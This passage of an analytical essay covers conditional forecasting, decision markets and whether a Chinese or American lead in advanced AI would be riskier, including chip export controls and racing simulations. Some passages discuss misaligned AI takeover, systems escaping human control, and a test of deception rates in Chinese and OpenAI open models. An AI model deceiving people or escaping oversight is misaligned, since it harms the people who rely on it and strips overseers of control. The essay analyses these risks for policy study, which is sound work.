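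There is little evidence from real markets. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Employees overpaid for the cheaper contracts, and features that fell below their opening price never attracted enough interest. Ford may have refunded bets on features it never tested, in which case employees would have risked little by overpaying. This pattern fits Dynomight's argument at least as well as the newer one.

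### Deciding at random

A random choice is independent of the circumstances around it, which is why drug trials assign patients at random. Dynomight proposed in 2022 that a decision-maker roll a 20-sided die after trading ends. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the prices as a guide. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker flips a coin to choose. Because bets pay out only when the choice is made by coin flip, the fair price is the interventional figure.

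The refunds are essential because without them, a coin flip that replaces the market's choice 5% of the time shrinks the correlation between approval and good times by only 5%. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise accept, since keeping the status quo is usually less harmful than adopting a bad policy at random. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random, which they would for the price to be unbiased.

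When a market rarely settles, traders have little reason to do research unless the stakes are larger. *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw* (2025), whose title refers to evidential decision theory, proposes making the random choice only 0.1% of the time. A sponsor would offer traders a subsidy of $10 million instead of $10,000 and get it back in the other 99.9% of cases. The expected cost is still 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000, and the post estimates that an insurer would take on the risk for about $10,010. Commenters pointed out that somebody has to set the money aside until the market settles. A sponsor with 1,000 questions could avoid most of that cost by announcing that only one of them, picked at random, will count.

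The post denies that futarchy has an evidential flaw, but its remedy changes the conditional market that the critics attack. It also claims that real markets already contain some of the necessary randomness, because people and institutions sometimes ignore good advice. That helps only to the extent that these lapses are unrelated to other influences on the outcome.

Computer scientists had already found a separate reason to make choices at random. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind power, depending on which has the higher market forecast of being profitable. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company picks wind, cancels the solar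 market and pays the expert nothing, because the expert has not improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the expert expects to earn a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then makes the worse investment, even though no confounder is involved.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), proved that honest reporting is always an expert's single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, so a decision-maker who wants these incentives cannot be certain of choosing the best option. The result considers one report at a time and leaves aside attempts to mislead other traders for later profit. Their solution divides the score for an option by the probability of choosing it. If a company picks solar 1% of the time, a solar forecast that would normally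 earn $100 earns $10,000. The expected payment is still $100, so the expert gains nothing by steering the decision. But as the chance of choosing the worse option approaches zero, the sponsor's largest possible loss grows without limit.

Chen and colleagues also show that a single expert can have an incentive to recommend the best option even when the decision-maker never chooses at random. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead scores forecasts against observable proxies for the consequences, so the score no longer depends on which option the decision-maker picks.

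Manipulation remains a problem if bets rarely count. In the 2026 argument's example, a contractor called Pork, Inc. wants a government contract worth B. Officials refund the bets 99% of the time and follow the higher price in 80% of those cases. The other 1% of the time they flip a coin, so Pork's bets on itself stand only 0.5% of the time. Pork could risk up to 0.99 × 0.8 × B ÷ 0.005, or about 158 times the value of the contract, before the scheme stopped paying. Defenders of random settlement answer that honest traders can scale up their bets by the same factor and take Pork's money. This works only if those traders have the capital and are willing to leave it idle for a 1 in 200 chance of a profit.

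### Asking who will build the first general AI

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people submit probabilities instead of placing bets. In 2025, forecasters answering *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. In 2026 the figures were 33.1% for Alphabet, 26.4% for Anthropic, 21.6% for OpenAI and 10.5% for "other". Here the leading actor is the developer of the first general AI, and that developer may not have the most capable system when a catastrophe becomes possible.

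In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was November 2030. Forecasters gave an 87% chance that a for-profit corporation would build it and an 11% chance that a government project would. On a separate question, they gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years later. These forecasts hardly constrain the evidential figures for each kind of leader. The extinction risk in futures with a government project could be anywhere from zero, if none of the total risk lay in those futures, to about 9%, if all of it did. Forecasters also have little incentive to predict extinction, since nobody would be left to reward them for being right.

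Conditional questions would fill that gap, and policy analysts want more of them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because a 20% chance of some event does not tell them whether an action would change it. The review recommends questions about how timelines or capabilities would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. The purpose is causal, but the answer to a question that simply begins "if the government invests more" is an evidential figure, which may partly reflect the reason for the investment, such as a rival having just pulled ahead.

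Random assignment would solve this, but nobody can randomly choose which company or country builds the first general AI. For elections, Hanson's substitute is a market whose bets stand only if the vote is almost tied, so that chance more or less picks the winner. The equivalent for AI would be a bet that counts only if two developers finish within, say, a month of each other. Its price would come close to measuring the effect of who wins, but only for close finishes. Alexander's method is also hard to apply to AI, because an AI race has no fixed date, like election day, by which all the relevant news is out.

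Better wording can still help a good deal. The question "If a Chinese company builds the first general AI, will there be a catastrophe within five years?" yields an evidential figure. To estimate the effect, a questioner can pick a date before the leader emerges, such as January 2028, and ask five questions. The first is how likely the race is to be close on that date. The other four are how likely a catastrophe is if each country goes on to lead, given a close race and given a wide American margin. The adjustment formula then combines the answers. These questions can be settled in the ordinary way, but the result is causal only if the margin in 2028 captures everything important that affects both the winner and the danger.

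A questioner can instead describe the intervention: "Keep everything as it is up to 1 January 2028, when two companies are level. A fire then delays one of them by three months and the other finishes first. How likely is a catastrophe?" This specifies the date, the background and the cause of the lead, so a forecaster has no reason to imagine a different past. But nobody can score the answer unless such a fire happens.

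If a government allocated a large computing centre by lottery among qualified companies, forecasts conditional on each company winning the lottery would be causal, because the draw would be random. The forecasts for the company that won could also be scored against what happened. However, they would estimate the effect of receiving the computing centre, and a company that received it might still not lead.

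## Arguments for and against a Chinese lead

No market or experiment has measured the effects of a Chinese lead in AI, so views on it rest mostly on argument. Two essays from internet forums reach different conclusions. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party), OscarD (2025) prefers an American lead. An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 starts from the same belief but concludes that a Chinese lead is unlikely and would not be much worse than an American one.

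In both essays, the leading actor is roughly the country with the most capable AI when systems that could escape human control arrive. Both writers mix claims about what a Chinese lead would cause with claims about what it would be evidence of, and the evidence claims depend on China's current position in AI.

### How far behind China is

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index of capability. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

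Most measurements from 2026 fall within that range. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average.

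In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the flagship model Anthropic had released a few weeks earlier in a text ranking on the Arena leaderboard. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

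Some sources give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7%, from Stanford's annual AI Index, and China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). A few points on a test can take months to gain, so these figures are compatible with the other estimates. The gap may also be widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could end up nine months behind. The causes include export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output).

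### Why a Chinese lead would probably be narrow

OscarD argues that because the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. The United States, on this argument, has a better chance of a large lead, which it could use to work on safety. A country that is a year ahead can pause for three months more easily than one that is a month ahead.

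This forecast is reasonable, and some arithmetic shows when it holds. The calculation assumes that the American margin at the decisive moment follows a bell curve centred on seven months, Epoch AI's average. The standard deviation, which measures uncertainty about the margin, has to be a guess.

| Standard deviation | Futures in which China leads | Average Chinese lead | Average American lead | Chinese leads shorter than 3 months | American leads shorter than 3 months |
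|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 8% | 2.3 months | 7.8 months | 72% | 14% |
| 12 months | 28% | 7.4 months | 12.6 months | 28% | 12% |

If the standard deviation is five months, China rarely gets ahead, and when it does, it is usually by a few weeks or months. If the standard deviation is 12 months, which might suit someone who expects the decisive systems to be many years away, the average Chinese lead is longer than the current US lead. So OscarD's premise depends on the decisive moment coming fairly soon.

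This calculation doesn't depend on China's government or culture. If the United States were seven months behind, American leads would be the narrow ones. The extra danger of a close race is therefore mostly part of the selection term, as it was in the invented table of close races and wide margins. A fair test would compare close races that China wins with close races that the United States wins. With the smaller standard deviation, 6% of all futures end with a Chinese lead of less than three months and 13% with an American lead that short, so both outcomes are likely enough for a forecaster to consider.

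How China gains the lead still matters. Selling it better chips could put it ahead only by first making the race close, so the sales would also bring the added danger of a close race. A long American pause could give China a wide lead, and by OscarD's own reasoning, China could then slow down without losing it.

A commenter on LessWrong noticed the same problem in a thread about why a Chinese win would be worse. The commenter attributed about two fifths of the harm to a higher risk of misaligned takeover and three fifths to a worse far future if no takeover happens. The commenter also warned that this split depends on what the question means, because a Chinese win is correlated with a close race, which probably brings more racing and more takeover risk.

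That caveat could change the answer a lot. The total harm can be treated as ten units, with four from takeover and six from a worse far future. In the invented table, who led caused only a sixth of the gap in risk between Chinese-led and American-led futures. If the same were true here, the harm from takeover would shrink to about 0.7 units, a tenth of a new total of 6.7. The commenter gave no such breakdown, and the true share could be much higher than a sixth. Still, anyone who accepts the caveat has to rely more on the argument about the far future, where China's values matter more than its safety practices.

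People do not always distinguish worries about takeover risk from worries about Chinese values. Another participant in the thread had heard the same person name each as the main concern on different occasions.

### Developers already under state control

OscarD's other evidential premise favours a Chinese lead. OscarD reasons that if China has taken the lead, the state has probably centralised the country's AI developers, which would reduce racing between Chinese projects and could leave more room for safety work. OscarD thinks this effect is fairly weak and that centralisation would bring its own problems.

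The premise makes sense as an inference from a Chinese lead, because a country short of advanced chips might have caught up by pooling them in one project. But it does not describe China today. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. If a lucky training run put one of those dozens ahead next year, it would have many domestic rivals close behind, and racing within China might then be worse than racing within the United States.

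Centralisation could also come after the lead, if Beijing took control of a company once it saw how powerful the company's models were. Centralisation would then be a mediator, and its benefits would count as an effect of the lead. But Washington might do the same to an American company, so the premise favours China only if Beijing is more likely to do so.

Removing both evidential premises therefore takes away one reason to fear a Chinese lead (closeness) and one reason to welcome it (centralisation). OscarD gives closeness much more weight, so removing both weakens the case for an American lead overall.

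### What remains of the case for an American lead

The main remaining premise about takeover concerns safety effort. OscarD's impression is that far fewer people in China than in the West deeply understand the risk of misaligned AI, so a leading Chinese project would do less to prevent a takeover. On this argument, which country leads affects the risk of takeover by changing how much effort goes into safety.

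However, OscarD grants that part of the difference exists only because the West leads in AI research generally. That part might disappear if China gained its lead through better research, since its safety research could have grown along with the rest of its AI research. It would remain if China got ahead through theft, because stolen models do not come with the people who know how to make them safe. So on this premise, futures in which China turns out to lead may look better than futures in which someone suddenly puts it in the lead.

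A reader, Joseph Chu, replied with a story that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told in an interview. Hinton had met a member of China's Politburo and thought the official was very serious about the risk of AI takeover. He considered China more likely than the United States to act on that risk. OscarD had not seen the interview and stood by the general claim. One official's concern is weak evidence about a whole government, but OscarD's claim also rests on an impression.

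Other forum commenters argue that China's censors might hide accidents and near misses that would have warned the rest of the world, as they hid information about the origins of COVID-19. They add that American courts, journalists and voters have more power to restrain a reckless project. An accidental lead would not immediately change China's institutions much, so this argument holds without the evidential premises, though it may not hold for a lead that takes decades to build.

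The rest of OscarD's case, which assumes that humans keep control of AI, does not rely on present-day repression. OscarD tentatively expects people in a Chinese-led future to live fairly well, partly because a government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* applies the same idea to the Uyghurs, arguing that if Xi Jinping put them in camps because he feared a revolt, he would have no reason to do so once revolt was impossible. OscarD is less sure, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure.

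OscarD worries more that a Chinese-led future would be decent but miss most of the good that is possible. Moral views have changed enormously over recent centuries, and OscarD expects that pluralistic societies would keep improving them but that a few party leaders would not. If civilisation spreads through space, the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be vast.

Taiwan is OscarD's most useful evidence here. It shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal and pluralistic, which suggests that the political system matters more than the culture. The comparison informally adjusts for culture as a confounder, but only approximately, because Taiwan is also smaller and richer than the mainland and has different allies.

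Wei Dai, a reader of the essay, was torn but leaned slightly towards a Chinese-dominated future. Dai thought that Western government might not survive advanced AI anyway, and that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is more common in the West. David Althaus replied with results from a survey he had helped run, which had more than 1,000 participants after filtering. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed making some people suffer forever, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Dai suspected that more Chinese participants than American ones had answered carelessly. Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, replied that someone answering at random would be very unlikely to meet its definition of consistent support, and that including inattentive participants hardly changed the result.

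Even a perfect survey would only describe China as it is now. Another commenter pointed out that the worldview of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the past century. It could change again, and some changes would also affect who leads. China might be more liberal than it is today if it overtook the United States by becoming more open to new ideas, or less liberal if it did so through tighter state control. A forecaster estimating the effect of giving today's leadership the lead has to exclude both changes.

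### Judging a leader by its conduct as a follower

The June 2026 essay is about which government would be more willing to stop a dangerous AI project. An interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, led the writer to think that a party obsessed with keeping power has a strong motive to prevent any AI from taking that power. On this view, thinking worse of the party's motives is a reason to trust it more to guard against a rogue AI.

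This is the essay's best argument, because the motive would exist whether China was ahead or behind. But a motive is not enough if nobody tells the leadership about the danger. The writer recalls Chernobyl and worries that local officials would hide a problem or fix it only superficially. An employee who noticed the problem would have to tell the party privately and hope that it listened, whereas an American could go to the press.

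For evidence that China really would slow down, the essay turns to its recent behaviour:

- China has refused Nvidia's H200 chips, even though the United States lifted its ban on selling them, and has put its own chip industry first.
- The Chinese government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Companies that cannot cut staff have less reason to buy AI.
- Private investment in AI was $12.4 billion in China in 2025 and $285.9 billion in the United States. Adding $56 billion, the highest estimate of Chinese government funding that the writer could find, still leaves China with less than a quarter of the American figure.

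The writer argues that a country trying to catch up needs to avoid delays, so if China accepts them anyway, it must be more willing than the United States to put other priorities ahead of AI.

But none of these decisions was a response to dangerous AI. Refusing American chips helps Chinese chipmakers, which China may need to compete later. The court rulings protect jobs. Low investment may be partly forced, since export controls limit what a Chinese company can buy. The writer also considers the possibility that Beijing does not expect very powerful AI soon. That would explain its relaxed pace, which might end as soon as a Chinese company took the lead and showed what the technology could do.

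Evidence like China's refusal of American chips should move a forecaster only a little. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% estimate that China would slow AI development for safety. They think China would refuse the chips with 60% probability if it would slow down for safety, and with 50% probability if it only wanted independence from American suppliers. The refusal should then raise their estimate to about 55%.

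Delay also affects a country differently when it is behind. The writer suspects that Chinese companies stay near the frontier largely by distilling American models. If so, they can invest less and still advance, because American companies pay for the exploration. If China led, it would have nobody to copy, and each month of delay would reduce its lead. But it would also have a lead to use up, which a follower lacks. A Chinese lead could therefore make Beijing either more or less willing to slow down, and no one can tell which from its conduct so far.

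There is also a selection problem, because a government that turns away good chips and invests far less than its rival will probably stay behind. If China leads in 2030, it has probably changed at least one of these policies, so they are poor evidence about how it would behave as leader. They are better evidence if China gains the lead suddenly and by accident, because the same officials would be in charge under the same rules, and only their incentives would have changed.

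The essay's comparison of models has a similar weakness. Some people fear that training models to follow Chinese censorship also trains them to deceive. The writer found no evidence for this and cites a test of open models in which the Chinese model GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5%, compared with 46.8% and 58.7% for two open models from OpenAI. The result is evidence against the idea that Chinese models are always more deceptive. But OpenAI's open models were not its most capable, and a model that trails the frontier may behave differently from the system that eventually leads.

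### American conduct while ahead

The United States has been ahead for years, so its conduct as a leader can be observed rather than guessed from its conduct as a follower. According to the June 2026 essay, that record is not reassuring. American companies ignored a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

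The lead has also not made American companies feel able to accept restraint. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how these companies invoke the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the same argument in an essay against safety regulation. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what the United States would do if it reached general AI a year or two before China. If it then let China catch up, winning would have achieved little.

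These facts weaken but do not refute OscarD's qualified hope that the United States would use a large lead to slow down. No single company holds the country's lead of about seven months. An American developer that paused for seven months might keep its lead over Chinese companies but lose to domestic rivals, so its refusal to pause is weak evidence of what a single national project would do. The dangers were also less obvious in 2023 than they might be when a model is close to taking over. An American government that saw such a danger might act differently, just as a Chinese one might.

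The June 2026 essay largely compares China's conduct from behind with America's conduct in front. Write B(country, position) for the probability that a country brakes when its AI becomes dangerous. Then

B(China, behind) − B(US, ahead) = [B(China, ahead) − B(US, ahead)] + [B(China, behind) − B(China, ahead)].

The first term in brackets on the right compares the two countries as leaders, which is what matters for choosing between them. The second is the change in China's own behaviour when it moves from leading to trailing. If every country is 20 percentage points more willing to slow down when it is behind, China will look 20 points more careful than the United States even if the two would behave identically as leaders. The bias could also run the other way if being behind makes countries desperate.

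In recent years, nobody has observed China leading in AI or the United States trailing. Seeing how the United States behaves when behind would help to show how much a country's position affects its conduct, but only if position affects both countries in roughly the same way.

### What would show that Chinese caution will last

The best evidence would be a sacrifice China made for safety while it was close to the lead in AI. For example, Beijing might block a Chinese model that had failed a safety test, even though an American company was about to release an equally capable one. China's conduct in fields where it already leads would be weaker evidence. Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index puts China ahead in robots, so a forecaster could check whether Beijing restrains its robot makers when safety conflicts with growth.

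Warnings from Chinese officials, such as the Politburo member whom Hinton met, are more relevant than the refusal of chips or the court rulings, because they concern the danger that the June 2026 essay is about. But the frontier models are American, and a country that is behind gains when everyone slows down, so China loses little by warning about those models.

China's leaders have also called for faster AI lawmaking, and new legislation could be more informative. A law that let regulators delay China's strongest models would require a real sacrifice, especially if they used that power when a Chinese company was about to overtake its American rivals. If they enforced the law only while Chinese models were well behind, that would suggest that China was cautious because it was behind and would stop being cautious once it caught up.

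## Racing, export controls and the size of the American lead

Many people who worry about misaligned AI still want the United States to race. Like OscarD, they reason that a country with a large lead has time to stop and make its systems safe. Stopping is part of what researchers often call the alignment tax, which is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make its AI safer. If a larger lead lets developers give up more for safety, widening the American lead should reduce the risk of misaligned takeover.

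Whether it does depends on what racing changes besides the winner, and on how the United States gets its lead.

### An early simulation

In 2024 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made an early attempt to quantify the choice between racing and holding back. In the post, the leading actor is the country that first builds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

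The program draws an arrival date for each country. The American date has a 70% chance of coming from a bell curve centred on 2035, with a standard deviation of five years, and a 30% chance of coming from a much wider curve centred on 2060. The Chinese curves are the same but one year later. The country with the earlier date wins. If the United States holds back, the program makes China the winner and delays the Chinese date by another four years.

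Next, the program draws a risk of doom (an existential catastrophe that the AI causes) and a value for the future if doom does not happen. The value scale sets extinction at 0 and a future in which an international consortium builds the AI at 1.

| Scenario | Average risk of doom | Standard deviation of that risk | Average value without doom | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | 7 points | 0.95 | 0.86 |
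| China wins a race | 20% | 14 points | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| US holds back and China wins | 15% | 13 points | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1 point | 1.00 | 0.98 |

To the author's surprise, racing came out ahead, with an average of 0.754 against 0.722 for holding back. Campaigning for a consortium beat racing if the campaign had a 20% chance of success, but not if it had a 10% chance. The averages in the table imply a break-even chance of about one in eight.

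The United States wins only about 53% of the simulated races. The program draws the two countries' dates separately from distributions that span decades, so a one-year head start hardly matters. In reality the two countries share most of the uncertainty, because if transformative AI is hard to build, it is hard for everyone. The author noticed this flaw and expected it to have only a slight effect on the result, but the effect is considerable. At 53%, the average risk of doom in a race is 14.7%, almost the same as the 15% for holding back, so roughly nine tenths of racing's advantage comes from the author's opinion of life under each country. If the United States instead had the 92% chance of staying ahead that the previous section calculated from a margin of seven months and a standard deviation of five months, the risk in a race would be 10.8%.

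### If holding back does not hand China the win

A reader objected that the simulation has China winning for certain if the United States doesn't race. Each side speeds up partly because the other does, so if the United States slowed down, China might slow down too. The author agreed that the United States could move more slowly and still have a better than even chance of finishing first, but did not know how to model that cleanly. The reader suggested using two probabilities of an American win, one with racing and one without.

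This change can reverse the conclusion. Looking only at the average risks, and writing p for the chance that the United States wins a race, racing and holding back are equally dangerous when

10p + 20(1 − p) = 15,

which gives p = 50%. Now suppose that after holding back the United States still finishes first 40% of the time, at a risk of 8% because it took more care. (These two figures are invented.) The risk of holding back is then 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 15 = 12.2%, and the break-even chance of winning rises to 78%. Racing would be a mistake at the simulation's 53% but still the safer choice at 92%.

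The reader also disputed the risks, arguing that racing is so bad for safety that an unhurried Chinese project would be less dangerous than an American one in a race. If so, racing would not be the safer choice even if the United States were certain to win. In a similar model that the reader had built but not checked carefully, racing looked bad unless the inputs were quite contrived.

The author replied that the inputs were meant to suit a typical reader. The author personally put the chance of doom at about 60%, mostly from races, and at about 45% if nobody raced. Those figures favour holding back, at least on extinction risk.

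### Which kind of figure the simulation needs

The author does not say whether the 10% and 20% figures are evidential or interventional. The reasons for giving China the higher risk are mostly causal, such as the alignment problem getting less attention there. None of them is about what one could infer about the race from a Chinese victory.

For the comparison the simulation makes, the intervention is the decision to race, and the winner is one of its results:

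P(doom | do(race)) = Σ P(doom | do(race), winner) × P(winner | do(race)), summed over the two possible winners.

The risks in this formula are evidential about the winner, so each figure is the risk given that a particular country wins. If China tends to win the races that were most dangerous anyway, that danger belongs in the Chinese figure, because those races are among the things that could happen if the United States decides to race. But the figures have to be interventional about racing, which means estimating what would happen if the United States chose to race. American leaders are more likely to race when China is close behind, so a forecaster who simply pictures futures with a race in them will picture too many close races.

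The break-even calculation varies the chance of an American win while keeping the 10% and 20% fixed. It therefore assumes that replacing a Chinese win with an American one removes the full 10 points of risk, which is true only if who wins causes the whole gap. In the invented table of close races and wide margins, who led caused a sixth of the gap. If that share applied here, a policy that raised the American chance of winning by 20 percentage points would reduce the risk of doom by about 0.3 points instead of 2.

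### Where a lead comes from

Even if we knew the effect of an American win, we would not know how much a larger lead is worth. A short forum post on AI strategy argues that the size of a lead is a poor variable for forecasting, because a lead's value depends on how an actor came to have it. Developers can do more safety work if they have more time in total. They also benefit from having more of that time near the end, when they can study systems that are almost dangerous instead of guessing what such systems will be like.

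To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the United States is 24 months from being able to build a dangerous system and China is 31 months away.

| What changes | US arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| Export controls slow China by 5 months | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| China slows itself by 5 months | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
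| Investment speeds the US up by 5 months | Month 19 | Month 31 | 12 months |
| The same investment, and China speeds up by 5 months in response | Month 19 | Month 26 | 7 months |
| Spies take the American system in month 25 | Month 24 | Month 25 | 1 month |

An American developer that wants to be first has until the Chinese date to finish its safety work. Export controls move that deadline from month 31 to month 36. Investment leaves it at month 31 but lets American companies reach in month 19 the point they would otherwise reach in month 24. If they really do stop there, the five months this frees are more useful for safety than five earlier ones. If they don't stop, dangerous AI arrives five months sooner. Controls are safer in that respect, because a leader that ignores safety still gets there no earlier than month 24.

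Rivals may also respond to American investment by learning from a breakthrough or deciding to hurry. The United States would then have spent its money on making advanced AI arrive sooner, with the same lead as before. The forum post mentions that the opposite can happen in some models of racing, where a competitor that falls far behind stops taking risks because it has little chance of winning. But those models assume that every developer knows how dangerous the technology is, which the post says is currently false.

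The second and third rows of the table have the same dates but describe different situations. If China slows down out of caution, it is probably using the time for safety, but a chip shortage leaves it with less computing power for everything, including safety research, and gives it a reason to build its own chip industry. If unused chips pile up during a slowdown, the final stage of development may go faster once work resumes.

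Preventing the theft of AI models preserves the seven-month American lead without speeding up AI development. Safety rules can help the United States compete in this way. California's SB 53, for example, requires large AI developers to report how they protect their unreleased models, and the same protections hinder Chinese spies.

"Making the United States lead" therefore refers to several interventions with different effects, and P(catastrophe | do(US leads)) has no single value until someone specifies which one. It also matters when the lead is measured, because a policy that widens it today may narrow it by the time the danger arises.

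### The case for restricting chips

The main American policy for slowing China is to restrict its supply of advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended this policy in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to matching American ones at a lower cost, and some people took this as proof that chips mattered less than expected.

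Amodei replied that training gets cheaper, perhaps by a factor of four each year, and that companies spend the savings on smarter models. AI that outperforms almost all humans at almost everything would still need millions of chips. If China could get them, both China and the United States would have such AI, and China might devote more of it to its armed forces. If China could not, the United States and its allies would have it alone for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become permanent.

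Amodei's stated aim was to keep China from military dominance, not to gain time. Supporters of controls have since added the safety argument, which Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) summarises. AI that builds its own successors without human help may be near, and Anthropic's side of the debate considers it dangerous enough to justify speed limits on frontier development. They argue that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, so Washington should restrict China's chips as tightly as it can.

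The two arguments recommend the same controls but different uses of the resulting lead. American developers don't pull further ahead of China while they pause for safety, so anyone who counts the permanent advantage and the safety work as separate benefits of a 12-month lead is counting the same months twice.

Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), compares the effects of chip policy and safety rules. He starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. The safety laws under discussion in 2025 required companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report the results. He estimates that these laws add about 1% to the cost of training a model, or 2% with the next round of proposals. A 2% increase would reduce the advantage from tenfold to 9.8-fold.

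For chips, he uses projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and with open sales of advanced chips, about twice as much.

If each factor of ten is worth one to two years, the United States loses three to six days to the safety laws. It loses six to 12 months if its chip advantage falls from 31 times to 10, and another eight to 17 months if the advantage then falls to two. The last two estimates are probably too high, because the projections count only the chips each country adds in one year, not its whole stock. Even so, Alexander is clearly right that anyone who opposes these safety laws because of China should care far more about chips.

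His 1–2% figure covers testing and paperwork, though. It leaves out stopping for months because a test went badly, which is the delay a large lead is supposed to allow for.

The conversion also predicts that a tenfold advantage in computing should have put Chinese models 12 to 24 months behind, but Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months. Alexander notes that each country's technical advances soon reach the other by imitation or theft. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, lists three American sources behind China's progress: smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, and distillation from American models. Chip controls can affect smuggling and renting but not distillation.

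### What the rules cover

The United States began restricting advanced chips in October 2022 and has changed course several times since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the newest. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide on sales to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The government wanted 25% of the revenue in return, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. As the previous section described, China turned the chips down.

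Renting chips remotely was a bigger gap in the controls. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that were illegal to ship to Shanghai, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count as one for this threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

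Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Secretary considers likely transit points. A gap remains in the United States itself. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad.

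### How much the controls widen the gap

China's own chips are a poor substitute so far. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Each has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to still be about four years behind in 2030, largely because of separate controls on the machines that print the densest circuits.

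Smuggling has been larger than defenders of the controls expected. Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the difference as a sign of smuggled chips. For 2026, Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in public statistics. The trade category includes ordinary servers, but prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per machine point to AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that is 750,000 to a million chips, not far short of the millions that Amodei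 wanted to keep out of China.

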